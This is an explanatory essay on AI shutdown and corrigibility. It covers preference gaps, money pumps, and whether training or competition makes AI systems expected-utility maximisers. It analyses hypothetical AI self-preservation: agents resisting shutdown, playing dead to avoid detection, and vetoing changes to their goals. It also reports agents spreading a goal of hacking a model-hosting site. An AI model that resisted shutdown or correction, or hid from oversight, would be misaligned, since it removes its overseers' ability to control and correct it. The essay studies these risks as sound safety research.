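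Petersen replied that Thornley does not rely on the agent picking at random between pressed and unpressed. The gap in the agent's preferences matters because an agent that finds both acceptable does not mind if probability moves from one to the other. Thornley's other conditions then determine what it does. The discussion led Wentworth to restate the problem in terms of behaviour, as wanting an agent that refuses to pay to have the button pressed or left alone but pays for better results within each case. No expected-utility maximiser behaves like this if the offers are varied enough. He agreed that an agent that kept such a gap in its behaviour, with no limits on its abilities or environment, would get round the main obstacle.

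He still suspected that the agent would close the gap by trading with itself. We can think of the agent as a committee in which one member cares only about worlds where the button is pressed and another only about worlds where it isn't. The members could agree to have the button pressed in some circumstances and not in others, depending on where each has most to gain. Petersen doubted that his agents would ever prefer such a commitment and asked for an example. Thornley's later coin toss is an example for neutral agents, because the robot makes sure it runs for a long time exactly when doing so has a high payoff.

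Another reader raised a shutdown case like the recruiter's two swaps by way of Lisbon, in which an agent that looks ahead might play dead to avoid detection and arrange to wake up later in a better position. Petersen answered that the agent may also stop at the middle option, so its preferences do not push it towards the last one. But they push it away from where it started, so an agent that cannot compare being on with being off may still have a reason to move between them.

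### Building the complete agent instead

In the same discussion, a reader questioned the need for agents with gaps in their preferences. If an agent with complete preferences could have produced the same behaviour, the reader wrote, "let's just build that complete agent". Petersen had shown that a single complete ranking may fail to predict the choices of an agent with gaps across several menus. The reader accepted this as a reason to describe agents as having gaps, but not as a reason to build them that way.

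The objection is stronger now that Thornley has proved that his agents have complete preferences at work, since somebody could try to write down their utility function directly. Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman have each proposed utility functions for shutdown, but Thornley points out that agents with these functions behave as if shutdown will never come. They have no reason to keep their off switches working, and they make long-term investments even when they will almost certainly stop too soon to profit. Other researchers have suggested giving an agent the false belief that shutdown is impossible, but the agent might discover the truth or distort its other beliefs to fit.

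Thornley's main reply is that Armstrong and Holtman specify a utility function but not how to train an agent to have it, whereas DReST is a training method that has worked in simple cases. He also expects the gap to be easier to train into an agent than good values, because the rule is simple and a trainer can directly observe how long a run lasts. Cullen and colleagues list this as a hypothesis they still need to test. If it is wrong, the proposal is much less useful as a safeguard against bad values.

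In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues argued for incomplete preferences on different grounds. They study a robot that serves a human and learns her preferences from her choices. If she is fully rational, the robot always has reason to leave her in charge. But forced choices between options she cannot compare make her look irrational, and the same happens to people who compare model answers for training data. A robot that is confident about what she wants and thinks she chooses badly has less reason to let her overrule it. A robot that allows for incomplete preferences does not mistake her inability to compare options for irrationality.

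Benavoli and colleagues address the shutdown problem by dropping the continuity axiom, rather than by using these gaps, which are in the human's preferences. When the human says "shut down", obeying her is infinitely more important to the robot than any task, so no amount of useful work can justify evading the instruction. Taken literally, this would also make the robot sacrifice any amount of useful work for the slightest increase in its chance of obeying. Thornley's agent, by contrast, will not give up even one paperclip to change when it shuts down.

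## Whether training, competition and self-modification give AI systems a utility function

Ordinary training tends to make an agent pick the same option every time, so Thornley needs a special reward to keep a preference gap open. Many writers on AI have made a bolder prediction. They expect capable systems to lose their gaps and circles whatever their designers intend, because inconsistent behaviour is expensive. One statement that Thornley collects in *There are no coherence theorems* promises that if you avoid certain destructive behaviours, "you will be behaving as if you have a utility function". The prediction has four steps:

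1. Behaviour that breaks the axioms is costly, because others can exploit it.
2. Competition, training or the system itself removes costly behaviour.
3. A system without such behaviour has a utility function.
4. A system with a utility function pursues goals, gathers resources, and resists people who try to change it or switch it off.

The philosopher Adam Bales analysed a closely related argument in 2023. He rejected each of its premises, but thought that weaker versions might withstand his objections.

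### What inconsistency costs

Grace imagines a creature that trades coloured balls and does not mind whether it gives ten blue balls or fifteen for a red one. A trader can be vague about an exchange rate in two ways, and each leads to a different kind of loss.

A loose trader accepts any swap in that range, in either direction. A dealer can sell it a red ball for 15 blue and buy the ball back for 10, so the trader loses 5 blue balls each round. If it starts with 100, it has 10 left after eighteen rounds, too few to buy another red ball.

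A stiff trader accepts no swap in that range. Suppose it holds a red ball, and a merchant offers 14 blue balls for it, then offers a red ball for 11 blue. The trader refuses both offers, although accepting both would have left it with a red ball and 3 blue ones. Because it has a preference gap, no merchant can force it to lose anything, but it misses sure gains.

Bales argues that being open to exploitation does less harm than it seems. The loose trader loses nothing until it meets someone who knows its preferences, wants to profit from them and has red balls to trade. Omohundro's driver wastes petrol without any dealer, but that gives a system reason to avoid only the circles it is likely to run into. And people usually take advantage of each other in ways that consistent preferences don't prevent, such as fraud, threats or using better information about the stock market.

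Making an AI system consistent also takes effort that could instead go into making it better at judging shares. Exact expected-utility maximisation over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable, so even a highly optimised system could only approximate it.

Bales points out that company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences, yet boards survive in highly competitive markets. He infers that these preferences do little harm or that the benefits of majority voting make up for the harm. Another explanation is that a board sets its own agenda, so a dealer could pump it only by getting motions put to the vote in the right order. A language model that deals with the public has less protection of this kind, since anyone can question it at length and find a circular preference before proposing a trade.

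Violating the continuity axiom need not lead to a sure loss. Suppose an agent prefers a good outcome to a middling one, but prefers the middling one to any gamble between the good outcome and a disaster, however small the risk. If the good outcome less a penny is still better than the middling one, the agent will pay that penny to remove a 10% risk of disaster, or a risk of one in a billion. The agent gets something for its money, though paying to remove so small a risk may look excessive. Bales adds that a fraudster who promised the agent infinite benefits for £100 might still fail, because the agent would compare the offer with other uses of the £100.

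### Competition

The processes that might remove inconsistency differ in what they penalise.

| Process | The loose trader's losses | The stiff trader's missed gains |
|---|---|---|
| Competition to survive | Penalises them | Ignores them |
| Competition to be the largest | Penalises them | Penalises them |
| Training by reward | Penalises them if they occur in training | Penalises them if they occur in training |
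| Training to predict human text | Ignores them | Ignores them |
| Self-editing | Removes them if the system notices and minds | Removes them if the system foresees the offers and minds |

Wentworth holds that selection reliably removes only the first fault. That claim fits cases where systems compete to survive. A dealer who finds the loose trader has a reason to keep trading with it until it has nothing left. Nobody has a similar reason to make the stiff trader miss more gains, and after three years it still has its 100 blue balls.

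But suppose a rival starts with the same holdings and values a red ball at exactly 12 blue. If the merchant makes his pair of offers once a month, the rival gains 3 blue balls each time and has 208 after three years. If investors and customers prefer the largest trader, the stiff trader will lose its place just as if it had been losing balls. Wentworth's claim is therefore more plausible where a system needs only to avoid ruin than where gains compound.

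Soares argues from ability rather than selection, since he expects sufficiently capable systems to take any free gains. The stiff trader could do this and still keep its preference gap by looking ahead, as the woman with the job offers did. If it knows about both of the merchant's offers, it can accept both.

Competition also penalizes systems for losing resources, whether or not the loss goes against their preferences. It drives out a perfectly coherent system that likes to give its coins away, and it can keep a system that hoards coins for no consistent purpose.

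### Training

Levine (2026) says in *Math for AI Safety* that selection against exploitable inconsistencies is one reason to expect agents that look like maximisers. He adds that most AI agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions numerically and so builds an objective into training.

Suppose a training session includes offers from both the dealer and the merchant, and the score is the number of blue balls the agent has at the end. The loose trader gains 3 from the merchant and loses 5 to the dealer, so it scores 98. The stiff trader scores 100, and the trader with a price of 12 scores 103. The score does not distinguish between losing balls and failing to gain them, so training works against both faults.

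Training on a score can close a preference gap even if the gap never made the agent miss a sure gain. If the trainers count a red ball as 12 blue, then trading one red ball for 14 blue earns the agent 2 points, even when no second offer follows. Over enough offers of different sizes, the policy with the best score values a red ball at 12 blue. The agent then has a complete ranking because its trainers had one. An AI system seems more likely to acquire a utility function this way than by being money-pumped, but this depends on the score the trainers choose, and Thornley's reward is designed to keep preference gaps open.

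The ranking may also differ from the one the trainers had in mind. Levine notes that agents often do not adopt their reward as their goal, especially where deployment differs from training. An agent rewarded for collecting red balls may have learned to collect heavy things if every red ball in training was also heavy. Levine thinks a theory that predicted an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without one, training may make an agent more consistent while leaving people unable to predict what it will consistently pursue. Bales suggests that systems will come closest to maximising expected utility in situations like those they met in training.

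Language models are first trained to predict the next token of text that people wrote. Nobody trades with the model at this stage. If the writers broke the independence axiom in the way Allais described, a model that predicts their inconsistent choices will score better than one that predicts consistent choices. Later stages, which train models to follow instructions or solve mathematics and coding problems, can penalise inconsistent choices, but only where they affect the result.

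### A system that edits itself

A system that can rewrite itself might repair its preferences without any outside pressure. AI Impacts lists what this would take:

- The system can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it is a logical relation among all its preferences.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates the system to become coherent.
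- The system is able to change its own preferences.

Losing money may not motivate an incoherent system to become coherent. Grace says it is unclear whether such a system should want to reform by its own lights, and she has separately illustrated the question with an example. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. By buying at one rate and selling at the other, they can get from any combination of apples and dollars to any other without making a swap they mind. Losing money then seems no worse to them than the swaps that led to it, and they have as much reason to become less coherent as more coherent.

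Grace doubts that real people are like this. Slightly incoherent people don't consider themselves indifferent between everything, and they seem to her to become more coherent over time. But she wanted an explanation that would also apply to alien AI minds. One possible explanation is that some preferences are firmer than others. If a system is sure that it wants more money and unsure about the price of apples, a falling bank balance gives it a reason to settle on a price. If all its preferences are equally firm, it isn't clear which it should give up.

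In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership no better than the first. Shah's objection applies here, since some utility function ranks this series of purchases highest. Grace replies that the program is under pressure to change anyway if it wants its user to have money. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the couple in conflict will probably drive off eventually.

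She also argues that when a system does reform, some results are much more likely than others. A creature that was vague about how much a red ball is worth will probably settle on something like 12 blue ones. It is unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin, or to make the exact series of trades it has already made. It will pursue roughly what it pursued before with less waste, just as a company gets more done when it stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. She concludes that pressure toward coherence is also pressure toward goal-directed behaviour.

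This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Shah's construction settles what AI systems will be like. It applies more clearly to the loose trader than to the stiff one, which has no conflict to resolve unless it notices what it is missing. Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is, and she points out that people still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years. Her argument is mostly about self-reform. She expects designers and competition to have similar effects but has not worked out those cases.

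Designers can have a reason to change an AI system even when the system has no reason to change itself. In Grace's example, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI is coherent and would have no reason to repair itself, but the two of you together have wasted money.

Repair can also look like a mistake to the system that carries it out. Bales considers an AI with circular preferences that builds a successor without them. The original prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the successor prefers A to C. The successor will therefore pay to replace C with A, which is a change for the worse by the original's preferences.

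Self-modification can also prevent exploitation without making preferences consistent. For example, the investor who violated independence could program herself to keep her $5 million ticket, but her preferences would still violate independence.

If AI systems repeatedly replace themselves with successors, this could also favour preferences about outcomes over rules about conduct, whether or not either makes a system exploitable. A system that wants there to be fewer murders has a reason to build successors that want the same, but one that only refuses to commit murder itself may build successors without that rule, unless it also cares how they behave.

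### What may be left when the waste is gone

An agent that remembers what it turned down, or that keeps to its plans, can avoid waste without maximising expected utility. Levine describes another alternative, which comes from theoretical neuroscience. Instead of a utility function, an active predictor has a goal in the form of a probability distribution g over what it will observe. It picks the policy with the lowest value of

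expected surprise − expected information.

The surprise at an observation x is −log g(x). A creature whose goal makes a body temperature of 37°C very probable finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. The information is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world from its observations.

Without the information term, an active predictor maximises expected utility, with utility log g(x). Adding the term means the agent can violate the independence axiom. Suppose its goal assigns probability 0.9 to warmth and 0.1 to cold, and it can always tell which it is in.

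| Policy | Expected surprise | Expected information | Difference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly warm | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Certainly cold | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |
| 90% warm, 10% cold | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The agent prefers warmth to cold, but it would rather run a 10% risk of cold than be certain of warmth. No expected-utility maximiser that prefers warmth to cold would prefer that risk. Similarly, the mother with one treat preferred tossing a coin to choosing which child would get it.

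Levine describes this direct preference for information as a substitute for planning that takes less computation, since an exact maximiser has to work out what each piece of information will be useful for. If computation is scarce, training and competition may favour such shortcuts over exact maximisation.

Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt on what competence requires of an agent. If an agent still chooses nearly the best action after someone changes how parts of its environment work, an observer can use its choices to recover an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. But the theorem assumes the utility function is known. Without further assumptions, an observer cannot work out both what an agent wants and what it believes from behaviour alone.

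Bales ends with a weaker claim than the original argument makes. He thinks optimisation will probably push AI systems toward behaving like expected-utility maximisers, mostly in situations that they often meet and that carry a real risk of exploitation. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works well enough for predictions about AI, though he does not argue for this.

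### A committee that wants more of everything

We can test whether the predictions about goals and resources require a utility function with the example of a machine run by two members, each with a veto. One values a tonne of steel at 2 and a tonne of copper at 1, and the other values steel at 1 and copper at 2. The machine won't swap a tonne of copper for either 1 or 1.2 tonnes of steel, or make either swap in reverse. It therefore has a preference gap, so it has no utility function over its stocks.

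The committee still takes any steel or copper it can get for free, because both members gain. Suppose it produces 10 tonnes of each metal a day, and somebody plans to switch it off for a day. Each member would lose 30 units. If giving up a tonne of steel would prevent this, one member would lose 2 units and the other 1, so both agree to give it up. If an engineer offers to rewrite one member's values, that member can veto the change when it expects to end up with less of what it now wants. The committee may be harder to change than a machine that adds up the members' units, because the machine would accept a change that hurt one member if it helped the other more.

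A committee like this pursues whatever helps every member, so its behaviour depends on where the members disagree. If one member wanted the machine off and the other wanted it on, they would never agree to spend steel on resisting shutdown. Thornley's proposal similarly depends on which options the gap is between, since a gap between steel and copper does nothing to make a machine easier to switch off.

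A utility function is also not enough to produce these behaviours. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* argues that maximising many utility functions would quickly lead to an interest in controlling everything, but makes exceptions for functions that are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. A chess program that considers only legal moves can play at a superhuman level without trying to acquire another computer.

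*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will seek it. Many arguments get from the first claim to the second by assuming that AI agents have goals and optimise them, often as expected-utility maximisers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the usefulness of survival does not show that AI systems will resist shutdown with catastrophic results. The committee shows that the missing assumption can be weaker than expected-utility maximisation, but its members still have goals and act on them.

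In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that the claim has much predictive value. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't always say which of its options gives it more power. The committee's members, for example, would disagree about whether 100 tonnes of steel or 100 tonnes of copper gives more power. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

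*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists goals that the literature expects of advanced AI, including self-improvement, self-preservation and preserving one's utility function. Some of the usual predictions need a utility function and others need less:

| Prediction | Does it need a utility function? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers resources | No | Aims that more resources would serve, and some foresight |
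| Improves its own abilities | No | The same |
| Resists shutdown | No | A preference for outcomes in which it keeps running, strong enough to justify the cost |
| Protects its goals from change | No | Aims for the future that it expects changed goals to serve worse |
| Tries to control everything | No | Aims that are hard to satisfy and reach far into the future |
| Chooses between any two options by a single fixed ranking | Yes | Complete and transitive preferences |
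| Judges gambles by their average utility | Yes | Independence and continuity as well |

Present systems can also act on goals they have only just picked up. Levine notes that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, hundreds of AI agents picked up from another agent the goal of hacking the site. They had to plan towards that goal, but they did not need a lasting ranking of all other possible outcomes.

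### Goals that people might not have to build

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that advanced AI would have alien goals and pursue them with disastrous results. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post from that September, discusses why people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are so confident that AI will be hard to align. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it. The post argues that people can be justified in such confidence even about something that has never happened, but says readers are right to be suspicious until somebody explains the reasons for it.

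In reply to the book, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that the concern is serious for systems that optimise long-term goals extremely hard, because even a small flaw in those goals could matter a great deal. But it argues that people don't have to build such systems, and it treats AI of intermediate ability as less worrying.

That reply depends on capable systems being able to avoid pumps without becoming long-term maximisers. They can, so developers have a choice, but other pressures will affect what they choose. Results are often easier to score than conduct. A trading firm learns its profit every evening, while a court may take years to decide whether the trades were legal. If developers train on results because they can be measured sooner, they will tend to get systems that pursue results, even if nobody tries to exploit those systems.
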